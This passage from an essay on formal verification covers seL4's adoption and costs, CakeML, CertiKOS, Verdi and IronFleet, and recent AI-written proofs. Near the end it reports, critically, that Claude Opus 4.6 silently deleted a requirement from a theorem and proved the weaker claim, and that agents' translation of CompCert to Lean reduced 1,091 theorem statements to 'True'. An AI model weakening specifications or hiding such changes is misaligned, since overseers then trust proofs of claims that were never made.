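Buyers' choices are evidence in the disagreement over the cost of proof, and they can be compared because seL4 has unverified relatives from the same group. According to Heiser's blog, microkerneldude, one of these, OKL4, ended up on billions of Qualcomm modem chips, and a version of its predecessor runs in the part of Apple's iOS devices that protects their secrets. Heiser could name far fewer uses of seL4 in 2019. Several defence forces used it in a small USB device that encrypts communications, and a second device, which connects one keyboard and screen to networks of different secrecy levels, was about to become a product. An American self-driving start-up used the kernel to keep its system safe, and Hensoldt Cyber, where Heiser was chief scientist, was building an operating system on it.

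The makers of the modem chips evidently wanted a small, fast kernel and bought one without a proof. But the comparison understates how much buyers valued proof, because for the first five years intellectual-property agreements made seL4 nearly useless outside the group's own research and teaching. Since its open-source release in 2014, nobody has been able to count all its users. Heiser also points out that a company with an existing product has to redesign it thoroughly before seL4 can make it more secure. Verification adds little to that work, because the seL4 team has already written the proof.

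In defence, a proof can save money for a customer who would otherwise need two computers. Heiser believed that the USB device was the first case in which a certification authority had accepted separation by software as equivalent to air gapping, which means keeping two systems physically apart. Few customers need two separate computers, however. Fisher and colleagues expect full proofs to remain too expensive for some industries, such as online entertainment, unless regulators, insurers or courts require them. Hoare pointed out that most of the cost of programming errors, which a US government report put at tens of billions of dollars a year, falls on users rather than on the companies that write the software.

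Companies have been more willing to pay for methods that prove less. Facebook's Infer automatically checks code for only a few kinds of error, such as following a null pointer or failing to release a resource. It took about four hours to check all of the company's Android and iOS code and less than ten minutes to check a typical change, so programmers could run it before every update. At Amazon Web Services, an engineer who wanted his colleagues to try model checking avoided its name and called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". Fisher and colleagues report that this helped people approach it with an open mind. The method had not changed, so his colleagues' reluctance had at least as much to do with the reputation of formal methods as with their cost.

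Specialists have noticed the same reluctance. Garavel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that companies were moving many engineers with formal methods expertise to other priorities, especially artificial intelligence, and that university courses were shrinking, probably because people thought them too difficult. A survey of the field can overstate such complaints, but they are hard to reconcile with a general belief that proof had become worthwhile.

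Academic recognition came more easily. The seL4 team received a Hall of Fame Award for the kernel from SIGOPS, the ACM's group for operating-systems research. When someone at the 2021 event pointed out that verification researchers had won several Turing Awards, DeMillo answered that prizes for academic research are a poor measure of success. He was right that prizes can't show whether a method is worth the expense, but the SIGOPS award shows that people outside verification took the result seriously, which is evidence that they believed such proofs were possible.

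What happened to the research group is also mixed evidence. In 2020 the team was setting up the seL4 Foundation, modelled on the bodies that look after Linux and the RISC-V processor design, to attract members and commercial sponsors. Later CSIRO, the Australian government research agency that had employed the group, stopped supporting it. An agency can drop a successful group for reasons unrelated to its results, but a finished proof, an award and a successful DARPA programme were not enough to keep the support of the funder that knew the work best. The work continued with other funders.

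Interest in formal verification has risen again recently, mostly for reasons unrelated to either project. According to Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), web searches for the term rose sharply over the past two years. Programmers now use AI agents to write code that no person fully understands, so they need another reason to trust it, and newer tools make proof quicker to use. But searching takes little effort, so a rise in searches is much weaker evidence of changed opinions than a company paying for a proof.

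## How did CakeML, CertiKOS, Verdi and IronFleet build on them?

The seL4 team's claim to have triggered other projects is easiest to check for the best-known ones, because their developers published what they had used. Four of these appeared between 2014 and 2016. CakeML is a verified compiler for a functional programming language, CertiKOS is a verified kernel for computers with several processor cores, and Verdi and IronFleet are methods for verifying distributed systems.

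Developers can build on an earlier project in three ways. They can reuse its code, proofs or formal definitions. They can adopt its methods, often because someone from the earlier team joins them. Or its success can encourage them by convincing them or their funders that the work is feasible. Reuse is easy to establish because the old component is present in the new system. Encouragement is much harder to establish because researchers tend to cite famous predecessors whether or not those projects influenced them.

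### CakeML: a compiler that compiled itself inside the logic

CompCert's proof doesn't cover the executable that people run. Coq translates the verified compiler into Caml, and an ordinary Caml compiler then builds the executable. A bug in either step could make the executable behave differently from the compiler that Leroy proved correct.

Kumar, Myreen and colleagues wrote in *CakeML* (2014) that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet fully verified a compiler for a general-purpose language. Full verification would cover both the translation from program text to machine code and the machine code of the compiler itself. They verified both for a substantial subset of Standard ML, a language from a family first developed for writing proof assistants.

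They had the compiler compile itself, which programmers call bootstrapping, and they did it inside the proof assistant HOL4. Call the compiler f. In HOL4 it is a mathematical function that takes a program and returns machine code. The argument combines three theorems:

1. A tool translates f into a CakeML program P and proves that running P on any input x gives f(x).
2. HOL4 calculates f(P) step by step, which yields the theorem f(P) = M for one particular list of instructions M.
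3. The compiler's correctness theorem states that, for every CakeML program Q, the machine code f(Q) does what Q does.

If we take P for Q in the third theorem, M does what P does. Since P computes f, M is machine code that provably computes f, and people can run it as a compiler. In practice the team went through an intermediate bytecode, and it produced and proved some parts separately, including the garbage collector and large-integer arithmetic. Many ordinary compilers also compile themselves, but their developers have to trust the compiler they started with. Here the first run took place inside HOL4, whose trusted core has about 1,000 lines.

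The finished system reads a declaration, compiles and runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. According to the theorem, it either stops with output that the language definition permits, runs forever after printing permitted output, or stops with an out-of-memory error. Unlike CompCert's theorem, this one allows for limited memory, but a system that always ran out of memory would satisfy it too.

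Programs that run forever are hard to handle in a proof by induction, which normally follows a run to its end. Leroy handled them with a measure that has to shrink. Kumar and colleagues added a clock to the proof, but not to the compiler. A program raises a special exception when its clock runs out, so every run with a clock is finite. A program runs forever exactly when it uses up its clock whatever the starting value, and the proof shows that the compiled code then also runs forever.

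Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal model of the processor and a little code that sets up memory and passes characters in and out. They also have to trust the definition of CakeML, unless they write their program as a function in HOL4 and translate it into CakeML there. In that case the definition only connects two proofs, so an error in it could not make the final theorem false.

On four small benchmarks, programs compiled with the standard OCaml compiler ran roughly four to seven times as fast as those compiled with CakeML. CompCert had come much closer to matching the speed of GCC's code. Kumar and colleagues chose a small trusted computing base over optimisation, and described CakeML as a complement to the work around CompCert, which concentrated on optimisation and mainstream languages.

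They did not claim to have used anything from CompCert, although they mentioned the "significant, high-profile results" based on it. The closer predecessor was Jitawa, a verified Lisp system that also ran as proved machine code but had a much simpler language and did not compile itself. CompCert's role as an example and a standard to reach is clearer in later work. In *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019) describe a new version that compiles through 12 intermediate languages. They write that CompCert showed that people could verify a realistic optimising compiler and "thereby encouraged significant interest in compiler verification". They add that much of this interest went into extending CompCert, and that verified compilers for functional languages had not reached the same level of realism.

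CakeML was linked to seL4 through Michael Norrish, who co-wrote the 2009 seL4 paper and was one of the four authors of the CakeML paper. He worked at NICTA, where the seL4 team was based, and the seL4 group lists the CakeML paper among its own publications. *seL4 in Australia* reports that the seL4 team used CakeML to write verified application components and part of the program that sets up access rights when a system starts. Thomas Sewell, first author of the proof that seL4 enforces integrity, was also first author of a 2023 CakeML paper. CakeML's *Publications* page lists later projects that build on the compiler, including one for a second functional language and one that checks the answers of programs that search for patterns in networks.

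### CertiKOS: one layer at a time

Zhong Shao's group at Yale reused CompCert itself. In *CertiKOS*, a talk about the project, Shao (2018) quotes the seL4 team on why complete verification matters, then gives seL4 as his example of "huge proof efforts", citing 11 person-years of proof for 7,500 lines of C. seL4 therefore gave the project both a reason to pursue complete verification and a result it had to improve on.

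His group responded by building the kernel in what it calls certified abstraction layers. A layer consists of data and a set of operations on it. The developers write a module M in C that uses only the operations of the layer below, L1. They then write a specification L2 of the operations that M provides, and prove that M running on L1 behaves as L2 describes. Developers of the code above can then use L2 without looking at M.

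Shao illustrates this with a queue of threads. In C, each thread's record has pointers to the previous and the next record, and the queue has pointers to its two ends. Removing the first thread takes about fifteen lines, with separate cases for an empty queue and a queue of one. In L2, the queue is just a list of thread numbers:

```
dequeue(queue):
    if the queue is empty: return nothing
    otherwise: return the first thread and keep the rest
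```

The CertiKOS team proves once that the pointers always represent the list. The seL4 team had proved the same kind of relation for its scheduler, but it also had to show that every kernel operation preserves the kernel's invariants. In CertiKOS, code above L2 can't touch the pointers, so only the operations in M can break them.

These proofs are about C, and the group wanted them to hold for machine instructions too. CompCert's theorem was about complete programs, so the group modified the compiler to create CompCertX, which turns a layer of C modules into a layer of assembly modules that satisfies the same specification. The group also verified about 400 lines of assembly by hand and joined them to the rest. The seL4 team had needed a separate proof to get from C to machine code.

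The first kernel, mCertiKOS, ran on a single core. The second, mC2, runs on several cores and has a separate lock for each piece of shared data, so different cores can work inside the kernel at once. Shao calls it the first verified concurrent kernel with such locks. A proof has to cover every order in which the cores' steps can interleave, and there are far too many to treat one by one.

In the group's model, a core must pull shared data into a private copy before using it and push the data back afterwards. If a second core pulls the same data in between, the model treats this as an error, and the team proves that it never happens. Other cores therefore can't observe what a core does between its pull and its push. This allows the proof to reorder the steps of different cores until each core's pull, private work and push are adjacent, and then merge them into a single step. A verifier can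 then reason about one core as an ordinary sequential machine, with a log of events that represents all the others.

Locks make this possible, and they need their own proof. The simplest kind in CertiKOS works like the numbered tickets in a shop. A core takes the next ticket, waits until the counter shows its number, and then has the lock. No two outstanding tickets match as long as there are fewer than 2⁶⁴ cores, so two cores can't hold the lock at once. The proof that a waiting core eventually gets the lock assumes that the number of cores is bounded, that the hardware gives every core a fair share of time, and that whichever core holds the lock releases it.

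The original code wrongly waited while the counter was smaller than the ticket. Suppose tickets run from 0 to 255 and then start again. Core A holds the lock with ticket 255, and core B takes the next ticket, 0. Because 255 is not smaller than 0, B enters while A is still there. The corrected code waits while the two numbers differ. The tickets on Shao's slide have 64 bits, and even very busy cores would take centuries to use them all, so few users would ever have encountered this bug, and no tester would have found it. Shao also reports that his group found errors in the code of a popular operating-systems textbook, and security flaws in its own kernel's functions for starting programs and allocating memory.

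According to Shao, mCertiKOS took one person-year and mC2 took two. The seL4 team disputes the significance of these figures. It argues that CertiKOS is a simpler, more restricted kernel that gave up performance to make verification easier, and that its main technique does not extend directly to seL4, though some of the ideas might. The two teams are rivals, but Shao's own account also suggests caution. He says the barriers to entry are very high because the work requires expertise in kernels, formal proof and programming languages, and his team had worked on all three for more than 15 years.

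seL4 and CompCert also helped CertiKOS get funding, since they were part of the reason for HACMS, a DARPA programme that helped to pay for the research. The group ran CertiKOS on two of the programme's vehicles, a quadcopter and a ground robot called LandShark. Another DARPA programme and the US National Science Foundation also funded the project, so it might have gone ahead without HACMS.

### Verdi: prove it on a good network, then transform it

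Distributed systems face problems that a kernel on one machine doesn't. The network can lose, duplicate or reorder messages, and any computer can crash. A developer who proves an application correct under these conditions has to deal with every fault at every step. *Verdi* (Wilcox, Woos et al., 2015) separates proving the application correct from handling faults. The developer first proves the application correct on an idealised network. A program called a verified system transformer then turns it into a version that tolerates faults, with a proof that the guarantee still holds.

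Their example is a service that manages one lock for several client computers. A server keeps a queue of the clients that want the lock, and the client at the front holds it. To release the lock, a client sends the server an unlock message, and the server removes that client from the queue and grants the lock to the next one. For a network that delivers every message exactly once, proving that two clients never hold the lock at the same time took an invariant with four parts and about 500 lines of proof.

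The lock service fails if the network can duplicate messages. Suppose client A releases the lock, and the network copies the unlock message and delays the copy. A then acquires the lock again, while client B waits behind it. When the old copy arrives, the server treats it as a new release and gives B the lock while A still has it. The developers prevent this by applying a transformer that numbers every message and ignores any message whose number it has already received. If they numbered the messages themselves, they would need a new invariant and a new proof.

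A transformer T comes with one theorem for all programs:

if S satisfies Φ on network N, then T(S) satisfies Φ′ on network N′

Here N is the well-behaved network, N′ is the faulty one, and Φ′ is the equivalent of Φ for the new system. This has the same form as the theorem for a compiler pass, where one proof also covers every program. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) calls Verdi "compiler-inspired".

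Wilcox and colleagues' largest transformer uses the Raft protocol to protect against crashes. The developer supplies a program for one machine, and Raft runs copies of it on several. The servers elect a leader, which puts the clients' requests in order, and a majority must store each request before any server acts on it. Verdi includes the first machine-checked proof that Raft provides linearizability, meaning that clients see the same results as if one machine had handled the requests one at a time.

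Verdi's proofs cover only safety, the property that a system never does anything wrong, so a lock server that never grants the lock would satisfy the theorem. Wilcox and colleagues left liveness, the property that a system eventually does something useful, to future work.

The Verdi team claims no specific debt to CompCert or seL4, writing only that earlier work had shown that verification could help produce extremely reliable compilers and operating systems. But they followed Leroy's route closely. They wrote their systems in Coq, had it translate them into OCaml, and compiled the result with an ordinary compiler, which leaves the gap between verified code and machine code that CakeML closes. Zachary Tatlock, a team member, had also worked on proving loop optimisations in CompCert. The team's method and Tatlock's earlier work are better evidence of borrowing from CompCert than the team's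 own acknowledgement.

### IronFleet: from a short specification to answered requests

In IronFleet, Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research verified two complete distributed systems. IronRSL runs copies of a program on several machines so that the program survives crashes, as Verdi's Raft does. IronKV is a key-value store that spreads its keys over several machines to handle more requests.

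IronKV's specification is 34 lines long and describes a single table in which clients can look up and change values. It mentions neither machines nor messages. The next level down is a protocol in which each machine holds some of the keys and can hand a range of them to another. The code is the lowest level, and two refinement proofs connect the three. The protocol's main invariant is that each key is in exactly one place, either on a machine or in a message in transit. If the network lost a message carrying keys, those keys would disappear and the refinement would fail, so each machine keeps resending such a message until it receives an acknowledgement.

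As in CertiKOS, IronFleet's proof has to deal with interleaving, because while one machine receives a message, calculates and replies, others do the same. The team required each machine to finish receiving before it starts to send in any given step. Since machines affect each other only through messages, a verifier can then reorder the events so that each step runs without interruption, and an outside observer would see no difference. This argument is called reduction, and Hawblitzel and colleagues cite a 1975 paper for it by Richard Lipton, who four years later co-wrote the attack on program verification. Their refinement method comes from Leslie Lamport, who defended verification in that dispute. Dafny, the team's verification tool, checks that the code obeys the rule about receiving and sending, but the argument that the rule makes reordering safe was made only on paper.

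The team also proved liveness, which it believed nobody had done before for a practical protocol. Safety proofs compare a state with the next one, but liveness concerns infinite sequences of states. Suppose C means "machine 1 holds the lock" and D means "a message passing the lock to machine 2 is on its way". To show that C always leads to D, the team uses a rule of Lamport's with three conditions:

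- Once C is true, it stays true until D is true.
- If machine 1 performs action A while C is true, D becomes true.
- Machine 1 performs A again and again forever.

The rule holds because the third condition guarantees that machine 1 will perform A at some later time. By then D is already true, or C is still true and A makes D true. The first two conditions involve only single steps, so Dafny can check them like any safety property. To meet the third, the team chose actions that are always possible, such as "if you hold the lock, pass it on; otherwise do nothing", and had every machine go through its actions in turn. A machine with ten actions that runs its main loop 1,000 times a second performs each action every hundredth of a second.

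The proof for IronRSL chains such steps together. If a replica receives a request and nothing happens, it eventually suspects the current leader and notifies a possible successor. Once the successor has received messages from enough replicas, it takes over, and eventually some leader stays in charge long enough to answer. No protocol of this kind can guarantee an answer under all conditions, so the theorem assumes, among other things, that enough replicas keep running without exhausting their memory and that messages between them eventually arrive within some fixed time.

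Hawblitzel and colleagues wrote IronFleet's code and annotations in Dafny, which passes the proof obligations to an automatic prover called Z3. The proof that every IronRSL step receives messages before it sends any took two lines, because Z3 checked all ten actions automatically. At other times Z3 timed out, and the developers had to hide definitions from it. IronFleet's two systems, IronRSL and IronKV, worked the first time the team ran them, apart from unverified parts such as the client. IronRSL reached a little under half the throughput of an unverified system, and IronKV was competitive with Redis, a widely used key-value store. Users still have to trust Dafny, Microsoft's .NET compiler and Windows. Fonseca and colleagues later found bugs in both IronFleet and Verdi.

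IronFleet drew the least on seL4 and CompCert. Its developers took most of their approach from Lamport and from Ironclad, a verified system they had built in 2014. CompCert does not appear among their 72 references. They write that the growing power of software verification had "emboldened several research groups" to verify entire systems, citing seL4 as one example. On this account, seL4 and IronFleet both resulted from better tools, and seL4 did not cause IronFleet.

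IronFleet changed at least one reader's mind. A blogger who summarised the paper in October 2015, in a post also called *IronFleet* (2015), would "happily" have told people that practical verification of non-trivial systems, especially distributed ones, was a long way off, but wrote, "Turns out it's a lot closer than I thought". CompCert and seL4 had been finished for six years by then. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, list CakeML, CertiKOS and IronFleet among recent breakthroughs and write that people had thought many of these results infeasible even five years earlier, which would also have been after both flagship proofs. If Klein and colleagues remember this correctly, many people accepted that a compiler and a small kernel could be verified without concluding that concurrent or distributed systems could be too.

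### Comparing the figures

The table gives the figures for the four projects, with seL4's 2009 proof for comparison. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Project | Year | Proof tool | Code | Proof | Person-years | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CakeML | 2014 | HOL4 | – | – | – | models of the processor and the language; set-up and input/output code |
| Verdi | 2015 | Coq | – | about 500 lines for the lock example's invariant | – | model of the network; translation to OCaml and its compiler; code that sends messages |
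| IronFleet | 2015 | Dafny with Z3 | 5,114 lines | 39,253 lines | 3.7 | Dafny, .NET and Windows; no tampering with messages; reduction argument on paper |
| CertiKOS (mC2) | 2016 | Coq | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | – | 2 | model of a multicore processor; fair hardware scheduling for liveness |
| seL4 | 2009 | Isabelle/HOL | 7,500 lines of C | about 200,000 lines | 11, or about 20 with tools | GCC; assembly and boot code; cache handling |

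seL4 needed about 27 lines of proof for each line of code, and IronFleet about 8. Much of the difference comes from what people have to write down. In Isabelle, the verifier writes commands that lead the prover through the argument. In Dafny, the developer writes down facts and leaves Z3 to look for the steps between them, so a short proof can hide a lot of work. Checking all of IronFleet one file at a time takes more than six hours. Isabelle also passes every step through a small trusted core, whereas IronFleet's users have to trust Dafny as a whole.

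The proofs also cover different things. More than half of IronFleet's lines deal with the protocols rather than the executable code, and liveness alone takes about 10,000. seL4 has no protocol between machines to verify, but its proof has to handle pointers, access rights and reusable memory. seL4 is also written in C, which needs more lines than Dafny for the same task, so the code columns don't measure the same amount of work either.

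The person-years are a little easier to compare if we include the work on seL4's tools. On that basis, the seL4 team verified about 375 lines of code per person-year and the IronFleet team about 1,400, including the time it spent working out its method. But the IronFleet team started with Dafny and Z3, which others had built, while the seL4 team had to write many of its tools and libraries itself. The CertiKOS team verified more than 3,000 lines per person-year, but its two person-years do not include the work that Leroy and his colleagues had put into CompCert.

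## How did people learn to do such proofs, and what does one cost now?

Shao's CertiKOS team could draw on more than 15 years of experience. Few teams could have followed CompCert and seL4 if every member needed that much experience, but the seL4 group's experience suggests that a team needs a few such experts and can train the others much faster.

### Learning on the job

Harvey Tuch was a junior PhD student when he and his colleagues ran their pilot on the L4 kernel. He had designed and written kernels but had to learn formal methods, and within two months he was doing productive proofs in Isabelle. A final-year undergraduate wrote most of the formal specification of L4's system calls, about 2,000 lines, in B, a specification language that many of the university's students already knew. The group had expected a culture clash between kernel programmers and theorists, but there was none,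 though each side needed about two months to appreciate the other's problems.

Two months is how long one student, Tuch, took to become useful, and he already knew kernels and worked beside Klein, an experienced Isabelle user. It doesn't include the time he would have needed to plan a proof of a whole kernel. Tuch and colleagues thought such a project would fail unless some members had long experience of formal methods and could judge what was feasible, and others understood the reasons for the kernel's design. So a shortage of people who could plan a large proof probably limited the number of such projects more than a shortage of people who could write one.

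The people who learned on seL4 later spread out to universities and companies. Ng's university course slides, *Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, list where the 13 people who wrote the 2009 paper went. Seven are at universities, including ETH Zurich, Cambridge and Peradeniya in Sri Lanka. Klein, June Andronick and Rafal Kolanski are at Proofcraft. Tuch is at Google, Philip Derrin at Qualcomm and Simon Winwood at Galois, an American company that specialises in formal methods. The slides don't show whether the people at Google and Qualcomm still write proofs, but Proofcraft sells them. Brecknell, writing for the seL4 Foundation in *Thank you Proofcraft, silver sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2026*, says the company takes on formal verification in general as well as work on seL4.

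CompCert spread skills in a similar way. Jean-Baptiste Tristan wrote his thesis on proved validators with Leroy, then worked with Morrisett at Harvard, and Tahina Ramananandro moved from Leroy's group to Shao's at Yale. Other researchers learned from the published proof by building on it. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists work that uses CompCert's definitions and theorems, covering concurrency, separate compilation, static analysis, methods for proving C programs correct, and verified kernels.

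Students outside both teams could learn from *Software Foundations*, a free online textbook by Benjamin Pierce of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues. Its chapters are Coq files with missing proofs for students to fill in. Coq checks each proof immediately, so beginners can make progress without a teacher. One exercise is to prove a small stack-machine compiler correct. Pierce, Shao and researchers at Princeton and MIT later collaborated on DeepSpec, which was funded by the US National Science Foundation and held summer schools in 2017 and 2018.

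We can't say how many of today's proof engineers owe their skills to CompCert and seL4. Some would have learned anyway, since universities were already teaching Coq and Isabelle, and we don't know how many. The best evidence of an effect is a small group of named people who trained on the two projects and then led or joined other projects.

### Estimating a proof before writing it

A manager who wants a verified program needs to know roughly how much effort the proof will take. The 2005 estimate for seL4 turned out well, but it relied on one pilot and the judgement of a few experts. Klein and colleagues later searched the finished proof for measurements that could replace such judgement, and summarised three studies in 2017.

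Researchers first counted the lines of abstract specification, executable specification and C code that each seL4 system call uses. The three counts rose together almost linearly, so a specification written early can predict how long the code will be. Function points, a standard industry measure of how much a program does for its users, predicted code size poorly.

They then compared person-weeks of work with final length for six parts of the seL4 proof and three specifications. A straight line accounted for 91 percent of the variation, though a good fit is not surprising with nine points of very different sizes. The fit was equally good for 24 individual contributions for which people had reported their own effort, but the line had a considerably different slope. A manager who knew how long a proof would be would still need figures from a very similar project to estimate the effort.

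The most interesting result concerns the length of the proof itself. Klein and colleagues measured the size s of a lemma by counting the different definitions its statement depends on. Within each project, the number of lines L needed to prove the lemma grew roughly as

L ≈ c · s²

with a constant c that varied widely between projects. Doubling the size of a statement therefore roughly quadruples its proof. The invariants in seL4 suggest a reason. If a kernel with twice as many operations also needs twice as many invariants, someone has to check four times as many pairs of operation and invariant.

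The formula also shows why it helps to divide a proof. Suppose a lemma of size s splits into two unrelated lemmas of size s/2. Together they need 2 · c · (s/2)² = c · s²/2 lines, half as many. In practice the parts overlap and someone has to join them, so the saving is smaller, but it is consistent with Leroy's division of the compiler into 14 passes and Shao's use of layers.

Nobody can use this formula to quote a price for a proof yet. The relation is much weaker unless one leaves out the definitions that the proof never uses, such as those included only because the lemma mentions a specific value where any value would do. An engineer can guess from experience which those are, but she knows exactly only after finishing the proof. A wider study by Blanchette and colleagues found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of some 200 Isabelle projects, although software verification was well represented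 among them. Klein and colleagues also measured size differently in each study, so they can't simply chain the results together. They concede that no formula will work for everything, since Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but took centuries to prove.

### Upkeep

All three studies covered only the first version of a proof. Software changes over time, and Tuch and colleagues had called it an open question whether verified code could stay maintainable.

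A machine-checked proof makes it easier to find what a change has broken. Engineers can rerun the proof, and the proof assistant reports every step that no longer works. Conventional certification has no equivalent, so an evaluator may have to review by hand everything the change affects. But repairing the broken steps is much more work than finding them. Users who skip the check have no guarantee, and Heiser warns that a seemingly trivial change to the kernel's code can void the assurance. He wanted the seL4 Foundation to certify which versions are verified, partly to stop companies from modifying the kernel and still advertising it as proved.

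Repairing a proof takes more work when a change touches more of the design. Small optimisations to seL4 had taken little work, while a new kind of capability took a person-year. According to *seL4 in Australia*, moving the proof from one version of the 32-bit Arm processor to the next was a minor change. The team expected to finish a proof for RISC-V in early 2020 and announced it that June. It also expected to finish verifying a new model of scheduling, in which programs need a capability to use processor time, in early 2020, but Proofcraft did not complete the functional correctness proof for that version, on RISC-V, until 2026. The group lost its main funder in between, so the delay reflects a shortage of money as well as the difficulty of the proof.

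Someone also has to pay to maintain the proofs. Australian taxpayers funded the original kernel, US government agencies paid for much of the later proof work, and Hensoldt Cyber paid for the RISC-V proof. Heiser says one reason for creating the seL4 Foundation was to share the cost of large verification projects. A company that relies on verified software therefore depends on continued funding for its proof.

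### A price per line

Supporters of verification often quote the costs in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), which puts the correctness proof of seL4 at $362 per line of code and the security proofs at another $78. Potts and colleagues compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a system certified at EAL6, a high level that still requires much weaker evidence. They declared that "affordability is no longer a barrier to security" and expected a similar project to cost about $200 per line, because the seL4 team had spent a lot of time learning and inventing methods.

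Three of the six authors came from the seL4 group and three from General Dynamics, which sold a related kernel and planned to bring seL4 to market, so the authors had an interest in a low figure. The figure is still plausible. At $362 a line, the kernel's 8,700 lines would cost about $3.1 million, or roughly $125,000 for each of the project's 25 person-years. A contractor that needed to make a profit would probably charge more than a research institute.

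The comparison is less reliable than the $362 figure itself, because the $1,000 covers designing, writing and certifying a system, whereas the $362 covers only the proof. A customer who needs a certificate would also have to pay for certification, unless the authorities accepted the proof in place of some of it. Potts and colleagues say that $200 per line is comparable to the cost of low-assurance software of a similar kind. Three years later, Klein and colleagues, citing the same cost analysis, wrote that verification cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. That would put ordinary code at about $72 per line, and even the hoped-for $200 would be nearly three times as much. The two claims are consistent only if they refer to different kinds of ordinary software.

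### Proofs written by AI

In 2017 Klein and colleagues wrote that automated methods could not yet find deep and large proofs. Early tests of language models on seL4 were consistent with this. In one, GPT-4 proved 20 percent of a selection of fairly easy seL4 theorems, even though nearly 40 percent of the selection needed only a one-line proof. In another, called FVEL, researchers trained two small models on seL4's proofs, and the better one proved 88 of 1,077 test theorems.

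*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes these earlier tests, reports raising the score on the FVEL benchmark to up to 77.6 percent. It illustrates the difficulty with a theorem stating that if the kernel contains no dangling pointers before two capabilities are swapped, it contains none afterwards. The seL4 team's proof takes three steps, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two of the strongest general models at the time of the test, both failed to prove the theorem. They misused a project-specific proof command and cited lemmas that don't exist.

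He and colleagues didn't ask a model for a whole proof. They trained small models, of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, to suggest only the next step, and surrounded them with Isabelle's own tools:

1. The model sees the current state of the proof and suggests several next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If it rejects a step, a program repairs it, for instance by replacing a lemma that doesn't exist with a similar one that does.
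3. Tools that search for counterexamples discard any state that turns out to be false.
4. The system continues from the state that the model's probabilities favour most.
5. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, an automatic prover that comes with Isabelle, tries to finish the proof.

Training on individual proof steps also provides more examples, since a five-step proof gives five, and seL4 has only about 20,000 theorems. Working with the system cut experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1 percent on average.

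The 77.6 percent is a share of theorems, not of work. If proof size grows with the square of statement size, a small number of theorems account for much of the work, and a system is likely to miss those. The seL4 team had also written and proved every statement beforehand, so the system was never tested on a false one.

Another worry is that models may have been trained on the proofs of seL4 and CompCert, which are public. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent for Coq that looks up lemmas by itself and revises complete proofs. The agent proved more than 90 percent of the theorems in a repository published after its language models were released, so memorization can't explain that result. On a sample from older Coq projects, it succeeded about as often as two general coding agents but cost 48.8 percent less than one and 17.3 percent less than the other. Many of the theorems people need are new,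 and researchers can now measure and reduce the cost of trying to prove them.

### A new proof in 96 hours

Lemmas from a finished project have the right size and shape because someone has already planned the proof. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) gave a model the larger task of proving a pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Coq's own programming language that Morrisett helped develop. The pass gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x) in f(y)". Paraskevopoulou had once started a proof of this pass and set it aside as too complex. She and a colleague had already spent several months proving a related pass by hand.

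She had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proof and limited herself to guidance and review. When the model tried to complete her abandoned attempt, it kept repeating itself without making progress. It did much better when she told it to start over and follow the structure of the related proof. In about 96 hours it produced roughly 7,800 lines, and she corrected only two commands herself. She supervised in between other work and didn't record her hours, so we can't calculate how much human time the model saved. The months spent on the earlier proof also included inventing the technique, which the model could copy.

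The model made two mistakes in the theorem statements that matter more than its speed. Its first version of the main theorem covered a compiled fragment on its own, but the theorem had to cover the fragment followed by any further code. Paraskevopoulou had to point out the need for this generalisation, which is the same kind that the stack-machine compiler needs.

She found the other mistake only later, during work on the top-level theorem. To show that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation, the proof needed the compiled program to use at least as many steps as the source. That is false for this pass, because calling a function can take three steps in the source language and two in the compiled one. The model deleted the requirement from the statement without reporting it and proved what was left. Coq accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of a weaker claim.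 The model eventually identified the problem and produced a counterexample, and the finished theorem covers only programs that stop.

### CompCert in six weeks

Wang and colleagues' project was much larger. In August and September 2026, one expert directed many AI agents in translating CompCert's proved core from Coq to Lean, a newer proof assistant popular with mathematicians. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and, from 17 September, on GPT-6 Astra. They turned 149,000 lines of Coq into 392,000 lines of Lean and proved all 4,908 theorems and other obligations on their list. The expert sent 1,071 messages, of which 951 organised the work and only three proposed a technical solution.

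The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most proofs for later. This first translation compiled without errors. Then other agents compared it with the Coq original and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become simply "True". Lean would have accepted a one-word proof of each, and the project would have looked almost a quarter finished. That comparison was the first of eleven rounds of review. Reviewing and repairing the definitions and statements used more computing than all the proofs. The table shows the share of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, from incomplete records:

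| Stage | Dates | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and trying out risky design choices | 11–17 August | 11% |
| Translating definitions and statements | 17–20 August | 3% |
| Reviewing and repairing them | 20 August–2 September | 59% |
| Rebuilding proofs automatically | 2–21 September | 27% |
| Guided work on the last 471 obligations, then integration | 21–24 September | 1% |

Some of the review was unnecessary in hindsight, since the third round found the last error with wide consequences. Two errors still got through. One was a theorem about floating-point numbers that had lost two assumptions about the number format. An agent failed to prove the theorem and constructed a counterexample, and the agents then restored the assumptions. A proof attempt can expose a false statement in this way, but it can't expose a true statement that is too weak, such as "True".

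There is no proof that the Lean version matches the Coq version. The evidence that it does is the agents' review and a large set of tests. For more than 18,000 programs, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code at each of nine stages. The tests would catch a wrong compiler pass, but they don't check the Lean version's definition of what a C program means, so users have only the review to rely on for that.

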